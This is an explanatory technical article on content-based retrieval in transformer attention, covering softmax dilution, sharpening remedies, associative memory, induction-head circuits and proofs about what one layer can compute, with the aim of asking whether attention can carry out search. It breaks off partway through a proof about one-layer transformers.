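# Content-based retrieval in transformer attention, and whether it can carry out search

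## What is attention, and what is search?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text cut into pieces, and computes a prediction from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models now use it. Its central operation, attention, lets the computation at one place in the text fetch information from other places, chosen largely by their content. Search is a much older idea from computer science. A search procedure tries out alternatives, scores them and pursues the promising ones, as a chess program does with moves or a route planner with roads. Attention and search both pick high-scoring items out of a set, but it is hard to say whether they have more in common without more technical detail.

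### One sentence through a transformer

*information flow in transformers*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, uses the example of a model that must predict the next word after "Fido is a", which ought to be "dog". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The 2017 design by Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens shared between English and German. In this example each word is one token, so the sequence has three positions. For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 design), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

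The sum is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. They think of it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own. The layers do all of that, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere and no access to the neighbours. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a layer as two additions to the incoming stream h:

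h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever it writes stays available to all later layers unless a component cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked well, "dog" gets a high probability. The 2017 model had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with six layers each. GPT-3 and related models keep only the decoder, and GPT-3 has 96 layers.

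The difficulty in the example is that almost anything can follow the word "a". What makes "dog" likely is "Fido", two positions back, so something has to carry information from there to here. That is the work of the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in every layer (eight in the 2017 model). Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors. The query encodes what the position is looking for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it hands over when a query matches. Vaswani and colleagues put the whole step into one formula:

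softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, stacked as rows. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which grows as the two vectors line up. Each key has d entries, 64 in the original model. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a usable range. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64, so scores are typically about 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings them back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger scores would push the softmax into a region where training has almost no gradient. Softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by the row's total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values.

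Suppose that at the position of "a" a head computes scaled scores of 3 for "Fido", 1 for "is" and 0 for "a" itself. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head returns a vector that is mostly the value from "Fido", with small amounts of the other two, and a fourth learned matrix maps it back to full width before it is added to the residual stream. The stream at "a" then contains information about Fido that the MLP and all later layers can use.

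So the lookup is soft, meaning it always returns a blend of values from different positions, though one score can be so much higher than the rest that nearly all of the blend comes from a single position. Many proofs use an idealised version, hard attention, which reads only the best-matching position or positions. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head's queries and keys determine where it reads from, while its value and output matrices determine what it carries over, so one can study the two separately.

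### What a position can read

During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so it must not have access to the token it is predicting. The decoder therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, making its weight zero.

A second restriction is less obvious and more important for search. A head in layer 5 computes its keys and values at every position from the stream as layer 4 left it, so it cannot use what layer 20 computed about "Fido". Together, the two restrictions mean that a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, and only what earlier layers have computed there.

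In the first layer, the position of "a" reads a vector for "Fido" that contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. nostalgebraist explains that this forces a trade-off. Early layers fetch data that has had little processing but leave many layers to work on it, while late layers fetch richer data with few layers left to use it. The restriction seems wasteful when a model generates text, because the model has already run "Fido" through every layer by the time it gets to "a", and the results are in memory. But the restriction speeds up training. Because no layer needs the output of a higher layer at an earlier position, a computer can process all positions of a training text at once, layer by layer, and get the same result as going word by word.

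If one lookup depends on the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers sets a hard limit on how many dependent lookups a search can make in one forward pass. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields the prediction for the next token. In a 96-layer model, it contains at most 96 successive rounds of attention, however long the text is. Some quite simple operations need more than one round. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

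Running the network again gets around the limit. A model that generates text appends its chosen token to the input and makes another pass. If it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, a result from the top layer at one position can re-enter at the bottom layer of the next, so fifty passes through a 96-layer model can apply as many as 4,800 layers in sequence. But a token chosen from 37,000 carries at most about 15 bits, while the residual stream at a single position holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later passes can still read the internal vectors at earlier positions, but only under the same layer-by-layer rule.

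"The transformer searches" can therefore mean that it searches over many passes or within a single pass. A search over many passes can be long, and part of it appears as readable text, whereas a search within one pass has to fit into the depth of the network and leaves no written record.

### Search and its varieties

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes problem solving as a cycle of generating candidate ideas, selecting one to pursue and evaluating its potential. In this report, a search is a procedure that generates alternatives, scores them, selects among them and repeats, and all four parts are required. Finding the largest number in a list involves scoring and selecting, but the result isn't used to generate new candidates, so it isn't the kind of search a chess program does. A computation is at most search-like if there is evidence for only some of these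 parts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans. It separates the purpose for which people optimize a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimizes for. The distinction between attention and search matters because only a system that searches in this way raises the worry that its goal might differ from that purpose.

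We can picture the alternatives as a tree, with the starting point as the root and each option leading to further options. The frontier is the set of alternatives that a search has generated but not yet explored. Kim and colleagues define it as the children of all visited states, minus the visited states. Search algorithms differ mostly in which alternatives they take from the frontier next and how many they discard.

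Greedy search takes the best-scoring option at every step and discards the rest. It uses little compute, but it cannot backtrack when a high-scoring first step leads to a dead end.

Breadth-first search explores every option one step from the start, then every option two steps away, and so on. It finds a route with the fewest steps if any route exists, but the number of options it has to keep in memory multiplies with each step.

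Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the most recent fork with an untried option. It needs to store little beyond the current path and the untried options along it, but it can spend a long time in a part of the tree that contains no solution.

Best-first search always expands the frontier item with the best score, wherever it is in the tree. Unlike greedy search, it keeps the options it passed over, so it can return to one when the current path turns out badly. *Policy-Guided Lazy Search with Feedback for Task and Motion Planning* (2022) gives the algorithm in about a dozen lines of pseudocode.

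Beam search advances one step at a time, like breadth-first search, but keeps only the k best partial solutions at each step, where k is the beam width. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, describe it as a pruned breadth-first search. With k = 1, it becomes greedy search.

A two-word example shows how the extra width helps. Suppose a language model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4, and the most likely next word has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search takes A and ends up with a phrase of probability 0.18. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both words and finds the phrase that starts with B, which has a probability of 0.36. Breadth-first search would find it too, but a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens allows about 50 trillion three-token continuations. Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best one, but Meister and colleagues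 note that for many language tasks it produces better output than an exact search for the highest-scoring text.

How much an algorithm has to store affects whether it can fit into a network. Accounts of beam search differ on what it stores. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) presents it with neither a priority queue nor a record of visited states, whereas *Policy-Guided Lazy Search with Feedback for Task and Motion Planning* has a version that skips states it has already expanded. The first version has to carry little more than k partial solutions and their scores from one step to the next.

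### Three questions about one network

A language model's weights come from training, so "can transformers search?" covers three separate questions. The first is whether any weights would make a transformer carry out a search. The second is whether training leads to such weights. The third is what researchers have shown inside a particular trained model. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

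The work of Kim and colleagues shows that an existing language model may search poorly even though a transformer can, in principle, implement search. They prove that some set of weights lets a transformer reproduce several search strategies step by step, but the proof assumes an idealised transformer with hard attention, no layer normalisation (a rescaling step in real models) and an arbitrary function in place of the MLP. They also trained transformers from scratch on records of those strategies, and the networks learned to approximate them. Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, did about as well in their basic test as picking frontier items at random, until they fine-tuned it on search records. In the controlled experiments, the environment supplied both the new options and their scores, so the network only had to select among them. These results concern behaviour and leave open what happens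 in the layers.

Researchers use other methods to examine the layers, and three recur in this literature. A probe is a small model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal vectors. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from a run on another input, to test what effect that vector has.

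A probe gives the weakest evidence of the three. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can encode information that no later computation uses. For example, a probe might recover the distance to a maze's exit from a network that never compares distances.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component, but it doesn't isolate which information the component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's internal vectors encode that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component may damage any of this information, whereas patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If patching a component moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component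 carries information about which landmark it is.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting vectors from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. A small effect from an ablation is poor evidence that a component is unused, because backup heads, which do little until another head fails, can then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. All these findings hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiments.

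Attention supplies some of the parts of a search. Every layer scores positions, selects softly among them and passes the result on. John Maxwell remarked in 2020 that this pattern sounds like beam search. It is less clear where new alternatives would come from, since a head can only fetch what is already in the stream at some position. Every repetition also uses up layers. It is therefore unclear whether a stack of attention layers can search.

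## How does attention find an earlier position by its content?

### A lookup table with inexact keys

A lookup table stores pairs of keys and values. Given a key, it returns the value stored under exactly that key, or an error if there is no such entry. An attention head works similarly, but it allows inexact matches and has no way to report an error. Its weights must add up to 1, so when no key matches well, the head still returns a blend of values from poor matches.

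Suppose a text gives a code number for each of three cities, Tokyo, Paris and Lima, and the keys at those numbers encode the city as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This is possible only if an earlier layer has carried each city's name to its number. If we ignore the division by √d, a query of (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, which puts only 58 per cent of the weight on Tokyo's number. A query six times as long in the same direction, (6, 0, 0), puts 99.5 per cent there. So the query's direction determines which entry matches, and its length determines how strongly the weight is concentrated on that entry.

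Two positions can match without having similar content. Elhage and colleagues multiply the query and key matrices into a single matrix W, so that the score between a reading position i and a candidate position j becomes xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where x is the residual stream. W is in effect a learned table of which features at one position match which features at another, so a closing bracket can match an opening bracket. A head's queries often have only 64 or 128 entries, so it compares the two streams on at most that many features. Since W doesn't affect what the head copies from a position, the head can match on a city's name and copy only a number.

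### Content and position

Attention has no built-in sense of order. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, note that shuffling the inputs of an attention unit just shuffles its outputs in the same way. (The causal mask changes this somewhat.) A head can therefore match on position only if the vectors contain information about position. In the 2017 design, the stream starts as a token vector t plus a position vector p, and in the first layer the score splits into four terms:

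(tᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢᵀWtⱼ + tᵢᵀWpⱼ + pᵢᵀWtⱼ + pᵢᵀWpⱼ

The first term compares only contents, and the last compares only positions. If the last term dominates, the head might always read the previous position, whatever token is there. If the first dominates, the head does content-based retrieval, meaning it attends to a position because of what its vector contains. The terms are added together, so a head can mix them in many ways. Suppose a matching token adds 6 to the score and closeness adds up to 2. A nearby match then scores 8, a distant match 6, and a neighbour that doesn't match only 2. The head finds matching tokens and, among equally good matches, gives the nearest about seven times the weight of the farthest.

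Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then depends on the content at the two positions and on the distance between them.

A model can learn to rely on position where its designers want it to use content. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, and to output the four-digit code of the document with the answer. They restarted the position count at every document and drew the codes at random. With 5,000 documents, twenty times as many as in training, one version of this model still chose the right document for 15 per cent of questions from MS MARCO, a set of search queries. The same version's accuracy fell almost to zero with codes that numbered the documents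 in order.

### How large the gap has to be

Suppose the right position outscores n − 1 rivals by a gap Δ, and the rivals all tie at a score s. Softmax gives the right position a weight of

e^(s+Δ) / (e^(s+Δ) + (n−1)e^s) = 1 / (1 + (n−1)e^(−Δ))

The common score s cancels, so only the gap and the number of rivals count. Solving for the gap that yields a weight w gives

Δ = ln(n−1) + ln(w / (1−w))

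For a weight of 0.9, the second term is 2.2. At n = 1,000 the first term is 6.9, so the gap has to be about 9.1, and at n = 1,000,000 it has to be about 16.0. If a head's gap stays at 9.1 while the context grows to a million positions, the right position gets less than 1 per cent of the weight, and the other positions together make up nearly the whole output, though each has a tiny weight.

The required score gap grows slowly, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, so a head with large enough score differences could still find the right position in a longer text. But training only on short texts does little to widen the gap beyond what those texts require.

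Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the gap between scores cannot keep growing as the input gets longer. If every score over n positions lies between m and M, the numerator of the softmax is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n·e^m, so no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n. They show that limits independent of n exist for any network that combines continuous MLPs with softmax attention over a finite vocabulary. The largest weight in every head of such a network therefore approaches zero as n grows, even if the head is sharp on short inputs.

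The context can be very long before the theorem rules out sharp retrieval, though. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of program code through two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread, the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model. Since Δ can't be larger than the spread, a head with that spread can put 90 per cent of its weight on one position only if there are no more than about 34 positions. The widest spread in the same model was 14.8, which raises the limit to about 290,000 positions, and the widest in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7, enough for any context in use. These are upper limits, since the highest score may exceed the second highest by much less than it exceeds the lowest. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out sharp retrieval at practical lengths, though it would have to come from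 the heads with unusually wide spreads.

### Dilution in trained networks

To isolate the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The network trained on sets of at most 16 items. Its average accuracy over ten training runs was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items, 89.7 per cent on sets of 128, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384.

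Some of that loss has a different cause. As a set grows, more items fall near the maximum, and the head has to distinguish scores that are closer together than those in training. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained softmax networks on this task and found errors of a few thousandths of the item range. Errors of that size hardly matter among 16 items, but among thousands they can give the wrong item the highest score. Hard attention would then put all its weight on that item. In a different network, which compared the items directly inside the layer, dilution caused nearly all of the loss. Its accuracy fell to 42 per cent at 4,096 items with soft attention, but the same weights were right at least 99.96 per cent of the time with hard attention.

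Gollapudi and colleagues looked for dilution in a language model. With 500 documents in the context, their main model picked the right one for 95.8 per cent of the MS MARCO questions. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, that fell to 0.2 per cent. They split the output of attention layer 19 into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. The right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the total size of the output shrank by only about a third. The layer was therefore still adding a vector of similar size to the residual stream, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

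The heads also became worse at ranking. At 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 still gave the right document its top score for 33 per cent of questions, but the model answered only 18.8 per cent correctly, so it sometimes failed to use a document that a head had ranked first. At 10,000 documents, the share of questions with any such head fell to 8 per cent. Dilution alone can't explain this fall, because softmax doesn't change the order of the scores.

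Part of the decline occurs because the task gets harder. When Gollapudi and colleagues filled the collection with misleading near-matches, a conventional retriever's score also fell, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent. That retriever compares one vector per document with the question and has no softmax over the collection. Google's Gemini-3-flash dropped from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent on the same test. Its decline resembles the retriever's, so without evidence from inside the model, it doesn't show dilution in particular.

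### Attempts to keep attention sharp

One remedy is to divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax, which widens the gaps between them. Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature whenever a head's weights were too evenly spread. In the largest-item task, this raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent with 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent with 16,384 items. They call the method ad hoc, and it can't help much when the wrong item has the top score.

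Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, ties the sharpening to the length of the input. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, multiplies every score by s·ln n, where s is a number that each head learns. A gap of Δ becomes sΔ·ln n, and the weight of the right position becomes roughly

1 / (1 + n^(1−sΔ))

Under SSMax, the weight on the right position rises with n if the gap Δ is larger than 1/s, which is about 2.3 when s = 0.43. With a gap of 5, ordinary softmax gives the right position 13 per cent of the weight at n = 1,000 and 0.015 per cent at n = 1,000,000, while SSMax gives it more than 99.9 per cent at both lengths.

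Nakanishi tested the idea on models with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The models had to recall a seven-digit number from a sentence hidden in a long text. The SSMax model remained fairly accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. In an 8,000-token example, none of the standard model's heads put more than a trace of attention on the number. Adding SSMax after training helped much less than training with it from the start. The comparison may overstate the benefit of SSMax, because Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary embedding fiftyfold in all the models without retraining them, and the standard model performed poorly after that change even on short texts. Dilution may therefore not be the only reason it failed on long ones.

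In the million-token test of Gollapudi and colleagues, SSMax raised accuracy from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. Keeping only the 256 best-scoring documents after layer 16 did slightly better, reaching 18.8 per cent, close to the conventional retriever's 20.2. SSMax widens the gap between scores, while the shortlist reduces the number of documents competing for attention. Both changes should reduce dilution, so the gains from each support the diagnosis that dilution was the problem. But even with SSMax, the right document got only about 2 per cent of layer 19's attention.

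It's also unclear whether ln n is the right factor, because it follows from assuming that all rivals score equally far below the top. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, drop this assumption and count how many rivals lie within each distance of the top score. They prove that this count determines how much sharpening a head needs. When they tried different powers of ln n on Qwen-7B-Chat, with texts longer than those it had trained on, a power between 2 and 2.5 gave the best predictions. When they let a small GPT model learn its own factor, as Nakanishi had done, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 best fit the learned factor. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that heads differ in how much scaling they need, so one factor for all heads is not enough.

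A more radical option is to replace softmax with a function that can give poor matches a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses one such function, α-entmax, in a simple case with k good matches and any number of poor ones. In that case, each good match keeps a weight of about 1/k, no matter how long the input is.

### Attention as an associative memory

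There is an older line of research on retrieving things by content. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged or partial one, updates it step by step until it settles on a stored pattern. The classical version can store a number of patterns roughly proportional to their length before they start to interfere. Later versions changed the update rule and stored far more. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended these to patterns made of continuous numbers, with the update

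ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

Here the columns of X are the stored patterns, ξ is the current state and β sets the sharpness. If the stored patterns are the keys, the state is the query and β is 1/√d, then one update followed by multiplication by the value matrix is one step of attention. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states this correspondence for a single head whose projection matrices leave the vectors unchanged. A Hopfield network repeats the same update until the state stops changing, whereas a transformer layer performs one update and passes the result to a layer with different weights.

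Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that such a network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with their dimension. The theorem depends on how far apart the patterns are and on what "stored" means, so it does not show that an attention head can hold almost unlimited information. A companion paper, *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (2020), counts a pattern as stored if every starting point in a region around it converges to a single fixed point in that region. The fixed point may differ slightly from the pattern, since softmax always mixes in a little of the other patterns. Patterns that resemble one another can share a fixed point, and a query near them then retrieves a blend of them.

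The theorem therefore shows that many well-separated patterns exist and that the update can tell them apart. It doesn't show that training produces such keys, or queries close enough to the right key. The separation of the patterns corresponds to the gap Δ. Suppose each key has 64 random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and a query is an exact copy of one key. After division by √64, the query scores about 8 against that key, while its scores against the others scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The matching key gets about 64 per cent of the weight among a thousand keys and 0.2 per cent among a million. A trained head can do better if its queries and keys have larger magnitudes, or worse if many of its keys are alike.

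### Recall with a growing memory and with a fixed one

Attention keeps a key and a value for every position, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Several other designs keep a fixed-size summary instead, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. The associative recall task tests how much this impairs a model's ability to retrieve earlier items. The model reads pairs such as "A 4, B 3, C 6", then "B" again, and must output "3".

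In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which mix information from near and distant positions without comparing queries with keys. The best gated-convolution models predicted text less well than the attention models, and differences in recall of information from earlier in the same text accounted for 82 per cent of the gap. On associative recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion. They then built a harder version of this task, multi-query associative recall, which requires many lookups in one sequence, as ordinary language does.

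Sanford and colleagues give a theoretical reason for part of this. In their sparse averaging task, each of N positions lists q other positions and must output the average of their data. An attention unit can do this with queries and keys whose size depends on q and hardly at all on N. A recurrent network, which reads the text once, carrying a state along, needs at least on the order of N bits of state. Roughly, it has to store all the data it reads because any of it might be needed at a later position.

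Newer fixed-memory designs try to use the space better. Linear attention, for example, adds up the products of values and keys in one matrix, which is read by multiplying it by the query. Retrieval is exact if the keys are at right angles to one another, but keys with 64 entries allow only 64 such directions, and further pairs interfere. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) lists DeltaNet and Kimi's KDA hybrid among recent designs. At each step, DeltaNet updates the matrix to correct for what it already returns for the new key. The KDA hybrid keeps ordinary attention in some of its layers. The Zoology figures date from 2023 and cover gated convolutions, so they don't establish how large the disadvantage is for these newer models.

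### Pairs and triples

Attention is a weak form of retrieval in one respect. Sanford and colleagues compare two puzzles on a sequence of whole numbers. In the first, each position has to report whether its number and one other add up to a multiple of M. In the second, it has to report whether its number and two others do. With M = 10, a position holding 4 should report yes in the first puzzle if the sequence also contains a 6, and a position holding 2 should report yes in the second if the sequence also contains a 3 and a 5.

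A single attention head can solve the pair puzzle. One way is to write each number x as a point on a circle at the angle 2πx/M and give the query the angle for −x. The dot product of query and key is then largest exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of M. With M = 100, however, the next-highest possible dot product is only 0.002 lower, so the head has to multiply its scores by about 4,600 to reach the gap of 9.1 needed for a thousand positions.

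This doesn't work for the triple puzzle, because a head scores one candidate at a time, and the 3 and the 5 are a good match for the 2 only when both are present. Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer can't solve the puzzle unless the number of heads or the size of their vectors grows as a power of N.

This is because a head's output carries little information about any part of the sequence. If we divide the numbers into two halves, each half affects the output only through a partial weighted sum and a total weight, which form a short message. But we can choose the numbers so that a triple exists exactly when two large sets, one encoded in each half, share an element. Checking for a shared element requires messages about as long as the sets themselves. This limit holds for any choice of weights, even if the MLPs can compute any function.

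The proof covers only one-layer transformers, though Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper ones have a similar limit. They also show that standard transformers can solve easier versions, in which the members of a triple are close together or contain hints about one another, and they suspect that language rarely requires the hard version. In the experiments in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), standard attention performed worse than methods that compare three items at once, even as depth and training data increased. Such methods require a lot of computation, since a thousand positions have a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples.

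Triples matter for search because following a route involves them. Mohsenvand contrasts two questions about a road map. A network can find the town nearest the start by scoring each town by itself. To find out whether two roads connect the start to the goal, it needs a middle town with a road from the start and another to the goal, so the answer depends on two links at once. Ordinary attention can still answer the second question by matching two vectors, but an earlier layer must first record in each middle town's vector which towns have a road to it.

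## Why does retrieval often take two layers?

In the road-map example, an earlier layer has to label each middle town before a later layer can find the right one. Language models do something similar with repeated text. After "A B C A", a good guess for the next token is B, because B followed A earlier. In a novel that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". The last position has to fetch B from an earlier position. But before the first layer runs, the vector at the last position contains only A and the vector at the earlier position contains only B, so a head has nothing to match on. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason the task takes two layers.

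### A circuit built by hand

Elhage and colleagues found the solution in small trained models. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the current position's vector. The vector at B then contains the information that B came after A, and a head in the second layer, called an induction head, can match on it. Together the two heads form an induction circuit.

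We can build one from one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1. A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1), and a start token with the vector (0, 0, 0) comes before the text. Each position has three slots: one for its own token, one for its predecessor and an empty one for later results. The first-layer head copies the own-token slot of the previous position into the predecessor slot of the current one. The table shows the first two slots after this step and the scores the second-layer head computes from position 5.

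| Position | Token | Own token | Predecessor | Score from position 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 10 |
| 4 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The second-layer head takes its query from the own-token slot, multiplied by 10, and its keys from the predecessor slots. At position 5 the query is (10, 0, 0), which matches only the key at position 3. Softmax gives that position a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 4), or more than 99.9 per cent. The value comes from the own-token slot, so the head returns almost exactly (0, 1, 0) and writes it into the third slot at position 5. The network's final matrix reads the third slot and gives B the highest score. Position 5 now holds three facts in separate slots, any of which later layers can use: its token is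 A, C came before it, and B followed the previous A.

The circuit needs the start token because the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. Without it, the first A would record itself as its own predecessor and compete with B for attention.

The start token also gives the head a position to attend to when no key matches. This happens at position 4, where C occurs for the first time, and the head as built would return a useless blend. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained induction heads attend to the start token in such cases. The value vector there is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. In the example, a constant score of 5 for the start token would be enough. The token would get 98 per cent of the weight at position 4 and less than 1 per cent at position 5, where there is a match.

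*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for this task, even if the first head matches only on position and the second only on content. Muşat and colleagues trained a model of this size on sequences of items and labels, and its weights came out much like the hand-built ones. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. In the second, a token matches its own copy among the tokens that the first layer retrieved. The remaining weights are mostly noise.

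### Three kinds of composition

In composition, a later head computes its query, key or value using what an earlier head wrote. The circuit above uses key composition (K-composition), since the induction head's keys come from the slot that the previous-token head filled.

Query composition (Q-composition) is another way to make the same prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of it in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and retrieves that occurrence's position vector. In the example, the head attends from position 5 to the A at position 2 and retrieves the vector for position 2. The induction head's query matrix shifts this vector one step forward, so the head attends to position 3. This works only if the residual stream contains position vectors, which rotary embeddings don't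 put there.

In value composition (V-composition), the later head passes on what the earlier one fetched. Suppose a second-layer head also attends to the previous position, but takes its value from the predecessor slot. Position 5 then receives B, the token at position 3, from position 4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. If each head puts 90 per cent of its weight on the previous position, 81 per cent of the pair's weight falls two places back. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads had little effect in the small model they studied, but speculate that such heads matter more in large models, where one could, for instance, fetch the subject of the previous clause.

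Q- and K-composition affect where the second head attends, while V-composition only carries information further. Q- and K-composition matter for search because search involves using the result of one lookup to choose the next. An induction circuit does this once. It scores positions and selects one, but it doesn't generate new alternatives from the result or repeat the process, so it is at most search-like.

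A circuit can also combine several retrieved facts in one match. Suppose the text is "A B D … C B E … A B". A plain induction head finds two positions that come after a B, one holding D and one holding E, and splits its weight between them. If the keys also record the token two places back, and the query also includes the token before the current B, then D's position matches on both tokens and E's only on B. If each match adds 10 to the attention score, D gets nearly all the weight. Some of the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues developed a first-layer head that attends further back than one token. In the model they analysed most closely, two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as well as on a previous-token head. They at first saw only K-composition with the previous-token head, because a bug had distorted the measurement. *What One Cannot,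 Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, where an earlier construction used three.

### Why one layer can't do it cheaply

One-layer models have a cruder substitute. A head can learn from the training data which tokens tend to follow the current one, attend to any of them that occur earlier in the text, and raise their probability. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models do a lot of this copying. It fails for pairs that the training data didn't contain, and it causes errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay", because attending to "keep" raises the probability of the same tokens whether the current token is "in" or "at".

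Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer solution has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. They start from a game in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so her message has to work for every i, which takes at least k bits. With fewer bits, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them wherever they differ.

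The second step turns the game into an induction task. Alice's bits go into every second position. Bob puts a question mark in front of the i-th bit and a 0 in front of each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct prediction after the final question mark is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit. A network that solves the induction task therefore gives Bob his answer.

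Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the task. As in the proof about triples, each player's part of the sequence affects a head's output only through a weighted sum and a total weight. The query at the last position is the same in every game, because the last token is always a question mark. In a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own bits and on where they stand. So Alice can work out her share of the attention without knowing anything about Bob's. She sends him the weighted average r of her values and her total weight Z_A (as a logarithm, to save space). Bob computes the weighted sum S_B and the total weight Z_B for the remaining positions, and gets the head's output from

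(r·Z_A + S_B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

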